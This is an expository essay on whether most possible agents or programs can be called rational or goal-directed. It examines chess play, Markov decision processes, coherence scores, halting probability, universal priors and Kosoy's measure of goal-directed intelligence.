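Probably every chess player in history has been irrational by the standard of perfect play. Shannon considered perfect play impractical and merely legal play trivial, and wanted a machine that played skilfully, somewhere between the two. In the discussion under his post, Manheim relays a related objection from Vanessa Kosoy. Only perfect play is optimal, but a player with an Elo rating of 2500 is better at winning than one rated 1800, who is better at it than one rated 1000. Many imperfect players are therefore still somewhat rational.

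Manheim replied that almost all possible chess programs would very likely fail this looser test too. He suggested checking what proportion of moves are blunders. Data on human games imply that the proportion is higher in positions with many legal moves, but those games were played by ranked players, who don't move at random. He also pointed to Brutus RND, the random mover with a rating of 255, though he found it hard to infer from this how many moves are good.

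The rating is better evidence than he allows. Suppose someone fills in Shannon's dictionary by picking a random legal move for every position, then plays a game from it. Each new position has a randomly picked move, so the game looks just like one of Brutus RND's. A typical dictionary should therefore earn about the same rating against opponents who vary their play. On the Elo scale, a player rated 255 can expect to score just over 1% against a player rated 1000. So if every such dictionary has equal weight, Manheim's conclusion still holds despite Kosoy's objection, because typical players are very bad at chess as well as imperfect.

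Manheim suspects, but hasn't proved, that his result extends to most Markov decision processes. A Markov decision process is a model with states and actions, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the action taken. A reward function defines a goal by scoring states or actions.

His guess is easy to confirm in the case where each action in each state has its own reward, drawn at random from a continuous range. The chance of an exact tie for the best action is then zero, so only one policy is optimal. With ten states and four actions in each, there are 4^10 policies, so about one in a million is optimal, and the share shrinks as states are added. But many policies can be optimal when ties are common, as when only a few states carry a reward or several actions lead to the same place.

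### A goal for every policy

These results all assume a goal fixed in advance, and a different goal can reverse them. On the board that allows illegal moves, only 20 of the 1,008 possible first moves are legal. If the goal were to lose, at least 98% of agents would achieve it with an illegal first move.

Every policy is optimal for some goal. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018) give a simple construction in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, a paper on inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour. For any policy, there is a reward function that gives 1 when the agent does what the policy prescribes and 0 otherwise. An agent that follows the policy receives 1 at every step, the maximum possible. Even the worst chess player in the world is therefore optimal for the goal of making exactly those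 moves in exactly those positions.

So unless someone fixes the goal or restricts which goals count, every policy is rationalisable, and the share of irrational agents is zero under every measure.

Mindermann and Armstrong point out that the same behaviour also fits an agent that is as bad as possible at its goal. This agent loses a point for each prescribed action and always picks the action with the lowest reward. The behaviour also fits an agent whose rewards are all zero and that simply acts that way. They call the rule that turns an agent's goal into behaviour its planner, and for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. Watching an agent for longer doesn't distinguish these explanations, because they all predict the same actions.

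Mindermann and Armstrong argue that preferring simple explanations is not enough to solve this, if simplicity means the length of the shortest program that produces both the goal and the planner. Any explanation of a policy contains enough information to generate the policy, so it can't be much shorter than the policy's own shortest description. The contrived explanation is hardly longer than that description, since it consists of the policy plus a short instruction to reward whatever the policy does. It is therefore among the simplest explanations, and a realistic account of a person's goals and biases would usually be longer.

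The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, and Mindermann and Armstrong acknowledge that it fails in some artificial ones. They conclude that inferring someone's goals requires assumptions that we can't learn from their behaviour. But their result concerns the combined length of the goal and planner. The contrived goal looks much worse if we compare its length with the policy's, as in Kosoy's definition of goal-directed intelligence, because stating the goal requires stating the whole policy.

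### Random goals and random choices

Another approach keeps all the goals but measures how many of them a policy is optimal for. Xu, Ngo and Soto (2024), in *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments*, propose a score that compares two ways of drawing a policy. In uniform policy sampling, we pick an action at random for each state, which requires a finite number of policies. In uniform reward sampling, we draw a random reward between −1 and 1 for each transition from one state to another, then pick at random from the policies that are optimal for those rewards. The score is the probability of getting the policy from a random goal divided by the probability of getting it from random choices. A policy with a score of 3 is three times as likely to come from a random goal as from random choices.

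Xu, Ngo and Soto also suggest allowing for imperfect agents by drawing a percentage at random and then picking a policy that earns that percentage of the best possible reward. This would give some credit to Kosoy's mediocre chess players.

The average score of all policies, weighted equally, is exactly 1, because the probabilities under uniform reward sampling add up to 1. This matters for Manheim's claim because it makes very high scores rare in every environment. For example, at most one policy in 1,000 can score 1,000 or more. Whether a typical policy scores close to 1 or close to 0 depends on the environment and on what the random rewards attach to.

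### A world with two states

We can calculate the scores by hand for a world with two states, A and B, in which the agent can either stay or switch. There are four policies: settle in A (stay in A, switch from B), settle in B, always switch, and always stay. Uniform policy sampling gives each a probability of 1/4.

Suppose first that rewards attach to states. The best policy is then to settle in whichever state has the higher reward. A and B each have the higher reward half the time, so the policies that settle in A and in B each score 2. The other two policies are never optimal, except in exact ties, and score 0.

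Now suppose that rewards attach to actions, so that staying in A, staying in B, switching from A and switching from B each have their own reward. Let the four rewards be independent and uniform between 0 and 1, though the range makes no difference. A very patient agent cares only about its average reward per step. It can stay in A for ever and collect that reward at every step, do the same in B, or keep switching and earn the average of the two switching rewards.

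If m is that average, switching is best when both staying rewards are below m, which has probability m². Since m has mean 1/2 and variance 1/24, the mean of m² is 1/4 + 1/24 = 7/24, so switching is best with probability 7/24. Settling in A and settling in B are each best with probability 17/48, half of the remaining 17/24. Always staying is almost never best, because an agent that starts in the worse state would gain in the long run by moving.

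Less patient agents discount the future. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward counts for 90% as much if it comes one step later.

| Policy | Random choice | Rewards on states | Rewards on actions, discount 0.9 | Rewards on actions, very patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settle in A | 1/4 | 1/2 | 34% | 17/48 |
| Settle in B | 1/4 | 1/2 | 34% | 17/48 |
| Always switch | 1/4 | 0 | 29% | 7/24 |
| Always stay | 1/4 | 0 | 3% | 0 |

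If the agent cares only about its next reward, it compares only the two actions available in its current state, and each of the four policies again has probability 1/4. So the probability of always staying can be anywhere from 0 to 1/4, depending only on how patient the agent is.

Always switching scores 0 if rewards attach to states, and 7/6 if they attach to actions and the agent is very patient. The scores differ because an agent can value switching itself only when rewards attach to actions. Similarly, a person who travels back and forth between two towns looks irrational if only the towns can matter to her, but not if she enjoys the train ride. The same problem arises with the shopper who buys a candy bar before lunch and sells one afterwards.

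John Wentworth, a researcher in agent foundations, used the same two-state world in a comment under the post. He thinks a test of long-term planning should ignore immediate payoffs. An agent that switches from A to B must then value B more, and one that switches from B to A must value A more, so no goal that ignores immediate payoffs fits an agent that does both. Complete indifference would fit any behaviour, but Wentworth would exclude it. In a reply, someone suggested checking whether an agent takes the shortest path to the end states it visits, and whether a single ranking of end states explains its choices. That would amount to Manheim's test for cycles, applied to end states instead of items.

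*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2024) later defined such goals more exactly, considering agents that value only the state of the world at some final time and can choose differently at different times. In the two-state world, the agent can always reach either state in one step, so only its last choice affects the outcome. Of the four possible rules for the last step, one always leads to the first state and another always leads to the second. Half of all policies are therefore optimal for some strict preference about the final state, however many steps the agent takes.

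### Testing the score

Larger environments have too many policies and goals for this kind of calculation. Xu, Ngo and Soto instead trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into groups. They generated 10,000 environments with ten states, four actions and a discount factor of 0.9. From a given state, each action always led to the same next state, and every state had an action that left the agent where it was. In half of the environments they rewarded a random selection of transitions and calculated an optimal policy, and in the other half they picked a policy at random. The classifier estimated the probability that a policy had been calculated for a goal. The score is this probability divided by the probability that the policy was picked at random, so an estimate of 80% gives a score of 4.

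That conversion works because the researchers made the two groups equal in size. In the two-state world, a policy with a score of 17/12 has a 59% chance of having come from a goal if half of all agents have goals. If only one agent in a million has a goal, the chance is about 1.4 in a million. Judging an agent by its score therefore requires already knowing how common goal-directed agents are, so the score can't establish how common they are.

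The most useful clue was how often a policy stayed in the same state, followed by how many other states it could reach directly from those it visited and how long it took to enter a loop. Policies that came from goals tended to stay put less and to have more states directly within reach. They may stay put less because of a pattern seen in the two-state world, where a quarter of randomly chosen agents always stay, while patient agents with random rewards on their actions almost never do. Combining the clues raised accuracy by only about one to four percentage points, and a small neural network did little better than a simple statistical model.

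These clues depend partly on the design of the environments, which always let the agent stay where it was. In less structured environments, where each action led to a random mixture of states, the optimal policies for 10,000 random goals were spread roughly evenly, and the most common policy appeared only one to three times. The actions there probably had similar long-term prospects, so their independent immediate rewards decided which was best. Random goals then produce much the same policies as random choice, and the score is of little use for telling them apart.

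But the evidence for an even spread is limited. If these environments also had about a million policies, the most common one would probably appear only two or three times even if two thirds of the policies were never optimal. Xu, Ngo and Soto call their model "somewhat hacky and inelegant", and note that other discount factors or reward distributions could change their results.

*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) extends the method to a simple video game and to language models. It uses sparse goals, which reward only a few states or transitions, as a stand-in for simple goals. In the small environments, the classifiers could not reliably distinguish policies for sparse goals from policies for dense ones.

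They had more success with Taxi, a game with 500 states in which the player picks up and drops off a passenger. They trained 50 policies on rewards in about 1% of the states and 50 on rewards in all of them. The classifiers learned to tell the two groups apart, with a test error (cross-entropy) below 0.2, compared with about 0.69 for guessing.

It is less clear what the classifiers had learned. Xu and Rivera damaged policies by changing 70 to 80 actions, so that the taxi got stuck in loops, but the ratings hardly changed. They then swapped the damaged policies' actions in pairs, which reversed every direction of travel but left the taxi parked in the same places. The ratings still didn't change. Xu and Rivera took this as strong evidence that the classifiers were measuring something like how often the taxi stayed put. They describe their tests of generalisation in Taxi as inconclusive. They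 also question whether the damage was a fair test, since it relied on Wentworth's standard, and ordinary training moved policies further from that standard.

For language models, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on maths problems with either dense scoring, on every token (a word or part of a word), or sparse scoring, on only one or ten random tokens in each text. A classifier using the models' internal activity identified the densely trained models with more than 70% accuracy, including on a second set of problems. It also labelled a model trained with direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, as sparse with about 66% accuracy.

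This is weak evidence about goals. The score on one token, averaged over the random choice of token, is the same as the score on all of them, so the models were trained towards essentially the same target, some with a noisier signal. The classifier may have detected the noise. Xu and Rivera warn that the classifier may have picked up features of the fine-tuning process, and they did not test it on other types of model.

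Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, criticise this method along with others. They ask how an observer could tell whether an agent has a particular goal or a more detailed version of it, such as winning a tennis match or winning it by a certain margin. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that such measures show only how well a formal model fits a system.

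One of their examples, aimed at a different measure, is a mouse in a maze that contains no cheese. Every path is equally good for getting cheese, so wandering at random looks the same as searching for it. Uniform reward sampling handles such cases. When an agent's actions don't affect its rewards, all policies do equally well, so choosing a policy by sampling a random goal is the same as choosing one at random, and every policy gets the neutral score of 1.

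The problem of detail is harder to avoid, as the policy of always switching shows. The score can be calculated once someone has specified the states, what can carry a reward, how the rewards are distributed and how patient the agent is. But Rajcic and Søgaard are right that behaviour alone doesn't determine those choices. In the two-state world, an agent that always switches looks either more goal-directed than chance or not goal-directed at all, depending on those choices.

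## Random computer programs

An agent that looked up its moves in a table of every chess position would be far too large to build. Real chess programs calculate their moves instead, so a measure over programs seems to fit what people mean by a space of possible minds better than a measure over tables does. But programs can be any length, so the measure has to cover infinitely many of them.

### Equal weights on an infinite set

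As we saw earlier, no probability measure can give every program the same weight. The usual substitute is limiting frequency, which is the value that the share of the first n items with some property approaches as n grows. The example of the squares showed that this limit can depend on the order of the list.

Some sets of whole numbers have no limiting frequency even in the usual order. Numbers that begin with 1 make up 11% of the numbers up to 9,999 and 56% of those up to 19,999, and the share keeps rising and falling between these values without settling.

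Programs don't have a usual order. Even ordering them by length depends on the programming language, because a program that is short in one language can be long in another. Hamkins and Miasnikov (2013), in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, prove that any set of whole numbers can be recoded to have any chosen frequency, or none. They spread the original numbers out ever more thinly and fill the gaps with a regular pattern of the desired frequency. A computer that could recognise members of either set could also recognise members of the other.

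### A coin flip for every situation

We can also give equal probability to each possible action instead of to each agent. Suppose an agent could face an endless list of situations with two possible actions in each, and a fair coin decides every action. This does define a probability measure over policies. The chance of matching a particular policy in the first ten situations is 1 in 1,024, and the chance of matching it in all of them is zero.

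If exactly one action is best in each situation, a typical policy is wrong half the time. The policies that make only finitely many mistakes, including the one that makes none, together have measure zero. Manheim's phrase "measure-zero subset" is therefore strictly accurate here, though it wasn't for preferences over a fixed number of items.

But the set of all policies that a computer can follow also has measure zero. There are no more of them than there are programs, so we can list them and cover them with a set as small as we like, as we did with the fractions between 0 and 1. Almost every policy is therefore uncomputable, meaning that no program gives its choice in every situation. The coin flips have probability zero of producing a policy that any AI program follows, whether rational or not. So the fact that rational policies have measure zero doesn't show that they are rare among programs.

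### Programs that halt

*Most Minds are Irrational* considers programs in general. Manheim suggests giving a program 1 point for the desired output, 0 for a wrong one, and −1 if it crashes or fails to finish in time. If the desired output is whatever the program produces, every program that finishes is rational. This is the any-goal standard, except that it excludes programs that never give an answer. Manheim concludes that the fraction of rational programs is uncomputable.

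A program halts if it eventually finishes running. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it halts. If such an algorithm existed, we could write a program that applies the algorithm to its own code and then does the opposite of the result, looping forever if the result is "halts" and stopping if it is "loops". The algorithm would be wrong about that program. We can confirm that a program halts by running it, but as *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) points out, we can't confirm that it never halts by waiting.

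Manheim cites the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who defined the halting probability, written Ω. This is the chance that a universal machine, a computer that can run every program, eventually halts when it is fed the results of fair coin flips, one bit at a time. The machine must be self-delimiting, which means that it detects where a program ends, so no halting program is the beginning of a longer one. The chance of producing a particular n-bit program is 2^-n, and Ω is the sum of these chances over all programs that halt. If the only halting programs were 0, 10 and 110, Ω would be 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 = 7/8.

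For a universal machine, Ω is uncomputable because knowing its digits would let us solve the halting problem. If we knew its first 100 binary digits, we could run all programs in parallel, adding 2^-n to a total whenever an n-bit program halts, until the total reached the number those digits give. Any program of up to 100 bits that was still running would never halt, because halting would add at least 2^-100 to the total and push it past Ω. An algorithm for computing the digits of Ω could therefore be used to decide whether any given program halts, which Turing proved no algorithm can do.

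### Building the answer into the machine

We can sometimes know an uncomputable number quite precisely. The more serious problem is that Manheim's fraction depends on the machine.

Given any universal machine, we can build a second one that first reads k bits. If they are all zeros, it runs the rest of its input as a program on the first machine. Otherwise it halts at once. The second machine is also universal, because it can run any program for the first machine once k zeros are added to the front. But a random program halts on it with probability at least 1 − 2^-k, which is more than 99.9% for k = 10.

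If we instead make the machine loop forever unless the first k bits are all zeros, it halts with probability at most 2^-k, which is less than 0.1% for k = 10. Both machines can do everything the original can, with programs only ten bits longer. By Manheim's standard, nearly all programs are rational on one machine and irrational on the other.

The same construction can make any program typical. We have the machine run a chosen program unless the first k bits are zeros. For example, a simple program can in principle play perfect chess by searching every possible continuation, though it would take far too long to be useful. If we build it into the machine with k = 20, more than 99.9999% of random programs play perfect chess. This very nearly defines away bad chess players, which Manheim thought one couldn't do, although he thought one could define away cyclic preferences. If we instead built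 in a program that always resigns, almost all random programs would always resign.

Müller gives a similar example for outputs in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*. On an ordinary machine, a random program has a chance of about 2^-1,000,000 of printing a particular string of a million coin flips. Müller builds that string into a machine that prints it whenever the program's first bit is 0, which raises the chance to more than 1/2. Calude and Stay note in *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt* that one can also shorten the program that tests a mathematical conjecture to a single bit by choosing the machine. On a more natural machine, a program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) takes 3,484 bits.

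### Counting programs by size

These machines are contrived, and ordinary ones might agree with each other. Several researchers have studied this by weighting all programs of a given size equally and letting the size grow.

Hamkins and Miasnikov did so for Turing machines, the simple computers that Turing used in his proof. A Turing machine has a head that moves along a tape, reading and writing 0s and 1s. It is always in one of n states, and its program is a table that gives, for each state and symbol, what to write, whether to move left or right, and which state to enter next. The machine stops if it enters an extra "halt" state. There are (4(n + 1))^(2n) such tables, which is 64 for one state and 20,736 for two.

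In this model, the tape has a left end and the head starts there. Half of all programs move the head left at the first step, so it falls off the tape immediately. If a program has many states, each step will probably lead to a state it hasn't visited yet, where the head is equally likely to move left or right. The head therefore moves like a random walk, which is certain to reach the left end of the tape eventually. Among programs with many states, about 69% fall off within five steps and 92% within 100.

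As n grows, the share of programs that fall off the tape before halting or repeating a state approaches 1. The share that halt therefore approaches 0, or 1 if we count falling off the tape as halting. Manheim's scoring penalises crashes, so on this model almost all programs would be irrational, mostly because they fall off the tape.

This argument fails if the tape is endless in both directions, another common model. Hamkins and Miasnikov show only that, with either kind of tape, about 13.5% of programs can't halt because they never mention the halt state. The share of such programs is (n/(n + 1))^(2n), which approaches 1/e². They also observe that if strings with syntax errors counted as C++ programs, almost every C++ program would do nothing. Whether these strings count therefore determines what a typical program does, though most programmers would consider the choice trivial.

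The share of programs that halt can differ completely between ordinary programming systems. *Generation and analysis of lamplighter programs* (2017) cites a result that almost all programs in the lambda calculus halt, while almost all programs in the SKI combinator calculus do not. Both are standard systems that can express every computation. The lambda calculus builds programs from functions with variables, and the SKI calculus combines three fixed operations without using variables. In the lamplighter language itself, the share of programs that halt stays away from both 0 and 1. For another machine, Langdon and Poli estimate that about 1/√N of N-bit programs halt, which is 10% of 100-bit programs and 1% of 10,000-bit programs.

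The answer can also depend on how we draw programs for the same machine. Calude and Stay prove that on every self-delimiting universal machine, the share of N-bit strings that are halting programs approaches 0 as N grows. The shares for all N add up to Ω, which is at most 1, so they must approach 0. This holds even on the padded machine above, which halts on more than 99.9% of random inputs. When we feed that machine random bits one at a time, it almost always halts within ten bits. It therefore almost always halts long before the end of a random million-bit string, which means the whole string is not a program. On universal machines that aren't self-delimiting, the share stays above some positive level, because a fixed fraction of strings run a simple routine that halts on every input.

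Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2015), in *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited*, try to avoid results that depend on accidents of a machine's design by considering only optimal machines. On an optimal machine, the shortest program for any output is at most a constant number of bits longer than on any other machine. They prove that on every optimal machine, the share of programs of up to n bits that halt does not approach a limit as n grows, so there is no correct percentage even after we choose a machine.

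Suppose we know how many programs of up to n bits halt. We can run them all until that many have halted, collect their outputs, and find the first string that none of them produces. That string cannot be described in n bits or fewer, yet we have described it using the count. The count must therefore take about n bits to describe, so it has almost no pattern.

A computable list of guesses can come close to every number between 0 and 1 infinitely often. If the share of halting programs converged, some of these guesses would be arbitrarily close to it. Each of those would give the first digits of the count without any further information, which is impossible if the count has no pattern. In fact, any computable rule for guessing the share, such as always guessing 50%, is eventually wrong every time by at least some fixed margin.

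How widely the share of halting programs varies still depends on the machine, because padding works on optimal machines too. Bienvenu and colleagues use one bit of padding to turn an upper limit of x for the share into either x/2 or (1 + x)/2. With ten bits of padding that makes programs halt, the share still fluctuates but stays above about 99.9%.

| Machine or language | How programs are drawn | Share that halt |
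|---|---|---|
| Turing machine, one-way tape, falling off is not halting | All n-state tables equally likely | Approaches 0 |
| Turing machine, one-way tape, falling off is halting | All n-state tables equally likely | Approaches 1 |
| Turing machine, two-way tape | All n-state tables equally likely | At most about 86.5% for large n |
| Lambda calculus | By size | Approaches 1 |
| SKI combinator calculus | By size | Approaches 0 |
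| Any optimal machine | All strings of up to n bits equally likely | Never settles |
| Any self-delimiting universal machine | All N-bit strings equally likely | Approaches 0 |
| Any self-delimiting universal machine | One random bit at a time | Ω, which can be close to 0 or 1 |

In the best-known result in this area, Calude and Stay prove that an N-bit program still running after roughly 2^(2N) steps can halt only at unusual times, those that have short descriptions. This is because a program that halts at time t provides a short description of t ("run this program and count the steps"), and most large numbers have no short description. The result holds on every universal machine, though the threshold varies. *Program-Size Versus Time Complexity, Speed-Up and Slowdown Phenomena in Small Turing Machines* (2011) found a similar pattern in two-state machines, where more than 63% of runs stopped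 within 50 steps and few stopped later.

The title *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt* is somewhat stronger than the theorem. Calude and Stay choose both a program and a time at random, and because there are infinitely many possible times, they have to give late ones little weight. In their main example, the small chance of halting late comes entirely from this weighting and would be the same for any program. Bienvenu and colleagues instead ask how long one must wait for all but a given share of the halting programs to finish. The answer involves the busy beaver function, which grows faster than any function a computer can calculate.

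How hard it is to predict whether a program halts also depends on the machine. Hamkins and Miasnikov show that on a machine with a one-way tape, running an n-state program for n steps is enough to predict the outcome correctly for nearly all programs, because in nearly all cases the head has fallen off the end of the tape by then. Bienvenu and colleagues show that on an optimal machine, every prediction algorithm fails on a share of programs that stays above some positive level as programs get longer.

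### The universal prior

We can give every program some weight, with more for shorter ones, instead of treating all programs of one length equally. If coin flips choose the bits of a program for a self-delimiting machine, each extra bit halves the program's weight. Ray Solomonoff used this idea in the 1960s to define a universal prior, which gives some weight to every computable hypothesis and usually more to those with shorter programs.

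An object's Kolmogorov complexity, K, is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while the results of a trillion coin flips almost certainly have no description much shorter than the string itself. One version of the universal prior gives each hypothesis a weight of 2^-K, so a hypothesis that takes 10 bits gets 1/1,024 and one that takes 30 bits gets about a billionth. This is one way to formalise Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations.

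If the hypotheses are agents, rational ones can get much more weight under this prior than under a random table of choices. Suppose that the program that plays perfect chess by exhaustive search takes 10,000 bits. Its weight is then at least 2^-10,000, or about 1 in 10^3,010. If we instead fill in a table of moves at random, the chance of getting any particular table is about 1 in 30^(10^43). The table needs a separate entry for every position, while the program needs only the rules and a method of search. But a program that always plays the first legal move it finds is shorter and therefore gets more weight. On an ordinary machine, the universal prior probably still favours bad players, though by a much smaller margin than random tables do.

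The main defence of the universal prior is the invariance theorem, by which changing the machine changes every Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant. If a translator of c bits lets the second machine imitate the first, then any program for the first machine will run on the second with the translator added in front, so an object's shortest program on the second machine is at most c bits longer than its shortest program on the first. The constant c depends on the two machines but not on the object, so it hardly matters for very complex objects.

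The padded machines satisfy the invariance theorem, but the theorem's additive constant can still change proportions enormously. Adding c bits to a program divides its weight by 2^c, so a translator of 1,000 bits allows weights to differ by a factor of about 10^301. Even if translation takes only ten bits in each direction, a group of agents with half the total weight on one machine could have anywhere from about 0.05% to 99.95% on another, assuming each machine's weights add up to 1.

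The theorem is more useful for prediction. Someone who uses the universal prior to predict a computable sequence of bits makes a limited number of errors, and changing the machine changes that limit by only a constant. A bad prior causes some extra mistakes at the start, until the data correct it. But when we ask what share of possible agents are rational, there are no data to correct the prior, so the answer depends entirely on the weights we started with. The constant is less of a problem for questions about an individual agent. For example, Vanessa Kosoy's score for goal-directed intelligence also changes only by a constant between machines.

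### Environments instead of agents

The universal prior can also affect what counts as a rational agent. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define an agent's intelligence as a weighted average of its performance across all computable environments. An environment receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. The agent's expected reward in each environment is multiplied by 2^-K, where K is the environment's complexity, and the results are added up to give the score.

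This prior is over environments, so it determines how much each environment counts towards an agent's score, not how common any kind of agent is. The chess computer Deep Blue scores poorly because it can do only one thing. A simple program that remembers which actions have led to reward scores higher, because it can learn something in many environments. AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter defined, gets the highest possible score because it maximises its expected reward under the prior, but no computer can run it exactly.

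Legg and Hutter acknowledged that changing the machine could change how agents are ranked, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machines were simple. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed how large the effect can be without this restriction.

They first construct an indifference prior, under which all agents are equally good. Suppose the agent cares only about its first m steps and has two actions at each. The new machine reads m random bits before the program for the environment. Wherever a bit is 1, the machine swaps the agent's two actions before passing its choice to the environment. For example, if an environment gives a reward of 1 for pulling the left lever and 0 for the right, half of its weight goes to a copy with the levers swapped. Each lever then has an expected reward of 1/2. The same happens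 at every step and in every environment, so the agent's actions don't affect its expected reward, and every policy is optimal.

Leike and Hutter consider this machine unnatural. It has no programs of m bits or fewer, and the result fails if the agent cares about more than m steps while the machine stays the same.

Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior is harder to dismiss. It can be built around any policy that a computer can follow, such as always doing nothing. The construction adds an environment that behaves exactly like the original mixture of environments as long as the agent follows this policy, but gives it no further reward once it deviates. They call this outcome hell. The new prior gives weight 1/2 to this environment and weight ε/2 to the original mixture, where ε is a small number.

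With ε = 0.01, the agent considers the threat of hell 100 times as likely as the original mixture. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so an agent that deviates can expect at most 1/101, or about 0.0099. If it expects more than 0.01 from doing nothing, it keeps doing nothing. Experience never changes these odds, because the two possibilities look identical until the agent deviates. In a game that rewards correct predictions, such a prior can make AIXI follow a policy that is right only a third of the time, which is worse than flipping a coin.

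It follows that any computable policy, even one that does nothing, can score as close as we like to the maximum intelligence under some universal prior. AIXI can score close to the minimum. We can either give it a dogmatic prior and measure its intelligence with an ordinary one, or keep AIXI as it is and change the measure. In the second case, we put nearly all the weight on an environment where AIXI's first action leads to the minimum reward forever and any other first action leads to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg–Hutter intelligence is entirely subjective.

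They also show that a weaker requirement, Pareto optimality, doesn't help, because every policy meets it. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. No rival can do this, because there is always an environment that rewards the original policy and punishes the rival at the point where they first differ. This resembles the earlier result that every policy is optimal for some goal.

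Leike and Hutter do identify one standard that some agents meet and others don't, whichever machine is used. It requires an agent's average performance to approach the best possible in every computable environment. But an agent can meet it by falling into a trap where its actions no longer matter, and meeting it requires a great deal of exploration, some of it likely to be very harmful or dangerous, so few people would call such an agent rational.

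These results show that a prior can be universal and still be dogmatic, though they don't show that the priors we would get from ordinary programming languages are dogmatic. Universality alone therefore can't justify a standard of rationality, so someone who measures the share of programs that are intelligent in Legg and Hutter's sense needs to choose a machine twice, once to weight the programs and once to score them.

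### The search for a natural machine

The obvious remedy is to find a machine that everyone should use. Müller tried to do this by comparing how easily machines imitate each other. The machine with the million-bit string built into it needs only one extra bit to imitate an ordinary machine, while the ordinary machine needs about a million extra bits to imitate it. If contrived machines are generally hard to imitate, we might be able to identify them without first deciding which machines are natural.

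Once a machine has read a bit, it behaves like another machine that receives only the rest of the input. Müller therefore imagined a random walk in which each random bit leads from one universal machine to another. If the walk spent a stable share of its time at each machine in the long run, averaging over all machines, weighted by these shares, would give a prior that didn't depend on any one of them.

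No such stable shares exist. Müller constructs an endless chain of universal machines that the walk may never leave. The walk moves from the first machine to the second with probability 1/2, from the second to the third with probability 3/4, from the third to the fourth with probability 7/8, and so on. The chance of following the chain forever is the product of these probabilities, about 29%. Müller compares the chain to a computer virus, because each machine mostly produces slightly modified copies of itself.

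A more general obstacle comes from relabelling every machine's outputs by a computable rule, such as swapping all the 0s and 1s. Relabelling doesn't change how the machines imitate each other, so a method based only on imitation must give an output the same weight before and after. But relabelling can turn any string into infinitely many others, which would all need equal weights. No probability measure allows that, so trying to avoid choosing a machine leads back to the problem of equal weights on an infinite list.

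Müller finds that stable shares exist for some restricted sets of machines, but relabelling such a set produces another that is just as good. He concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail, because there is always more than one way to encode things as strings. He argues for this conclusion but does not prove it for all possible methods, and someone might still have a reason to prefer one encoding. In *Law without law* (2017), a later work on the foundations of physics, he chooses an arbitrary universal machine.

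A more modest proposal is to choose a reference machine and allow only machines with short translators to and from it. Legg and Hutter similarly suggest limiting the number of states and symbols a machine may have. These rules would exclude Müller's million-bit example and limit how much the choice of machine can matter. If all translators are ten bits or shorter, a group with a trillionth of the weight on the reference machine has at most about a billionth on any other allowed machine.

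Leike and Hutter object that this only moves the problem to the choice of reference machine. Their calculations also suggest that a dogmatic prior can have fairly short translators. With ε = 0.01, the dogmatic machine needs only seven extra bits to run the ordinary one. In the other direction, the translator mainly has to describe the ordinary machine, the policy and ε, and this description is short if the policy is to do nothing. Requiring short translators therefore excludes complicated dogmas more reliably than simple ones.

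The same is true of measures over agents. To make a program typical, we need a translator that contains it, so a limit of 5,000 bits would keep us from building in a 10,000-bit chess program. But an agent that ranks ten items and always chooses the higher-ranked of any two might need only a few hundred bits, so we could still choose a machine within the limit on which nearly all programs have transitive preferences. A much stricter limit would rule this out, but it would also exclude many ordinary programming languages, whose translators are often thousands of bits long.

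## Claims meant to hold under many measures at once

If no measure over agents is the natural one, we can try to prove a result for a whole class of measures, so that nobody has to defend a particular choice. No single figure for the share of agents that are rational can hold under every measure, because a measure can put all its weight on one rational agent, making the share 100%, or on one irrational agent, making it zero. A general result must therefore either specify how the answer depends on the measure or exclude some measures. Vanessa Kosoy's claims about goal-directed intelligence let the answer depend on the measure, while results about randomly chosen goals exclude some measures.

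### A score for goal-directedness

Rajcic and Søgaard distinguish tests of an agent's behaviour from tests that look for goals in its internal states. Kosoy wanted to see how much we can learn from behaviour alone. Every policy is optimal for some goal, so optimality alone isn't evidence that behaviour is goal-directed. She suggests that behaviour is goal-directed if it is much more complicated than the goal and beliefs that explain it.

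A policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if, for some goal U and prior ζ (the agent's beliefs about its environment), every policy π′ that does at least as well as π at U, judged by ζ, takes at least g more bits to describe than U and ζ together. In symbols, K(π′) ≥ K(U) + K(ζ) + g. The policy's score is the highest such g across all goals and priors.

Suppose a delivery robot is good at getting parcels to the right doors, and the shortest program that would do at least as well takes 500 bits. (A real one would take far more.) If the goal takes 60 bits and the beliefs take 40, g is 500 − 60 − 40 = 400. The robot's own program might take 700 bits because it also makes the robot beep, but the extra 200 bits don't increase g, since a robot that didn't beep would deliver parcels just as well.

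We could instead explain the robot as having the goal of doing exactly what it does. Stating that goal takes 700 bits for the whole policy and a few more for the instruction to reward it. The robot's own 700-bit program achieves the goal perfectly, so this explanation gives a g of about zero. A goal that values all outcomes equally does no better, because the shortest possible policy achieves it as well as the robot does.

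A reader objected to Kosoy that the copying goal can turn any policy into a goal with minimal overhead. She replied that a minimal overhead is far too large. A policy scores well only if the goal is much shorter than the policy.

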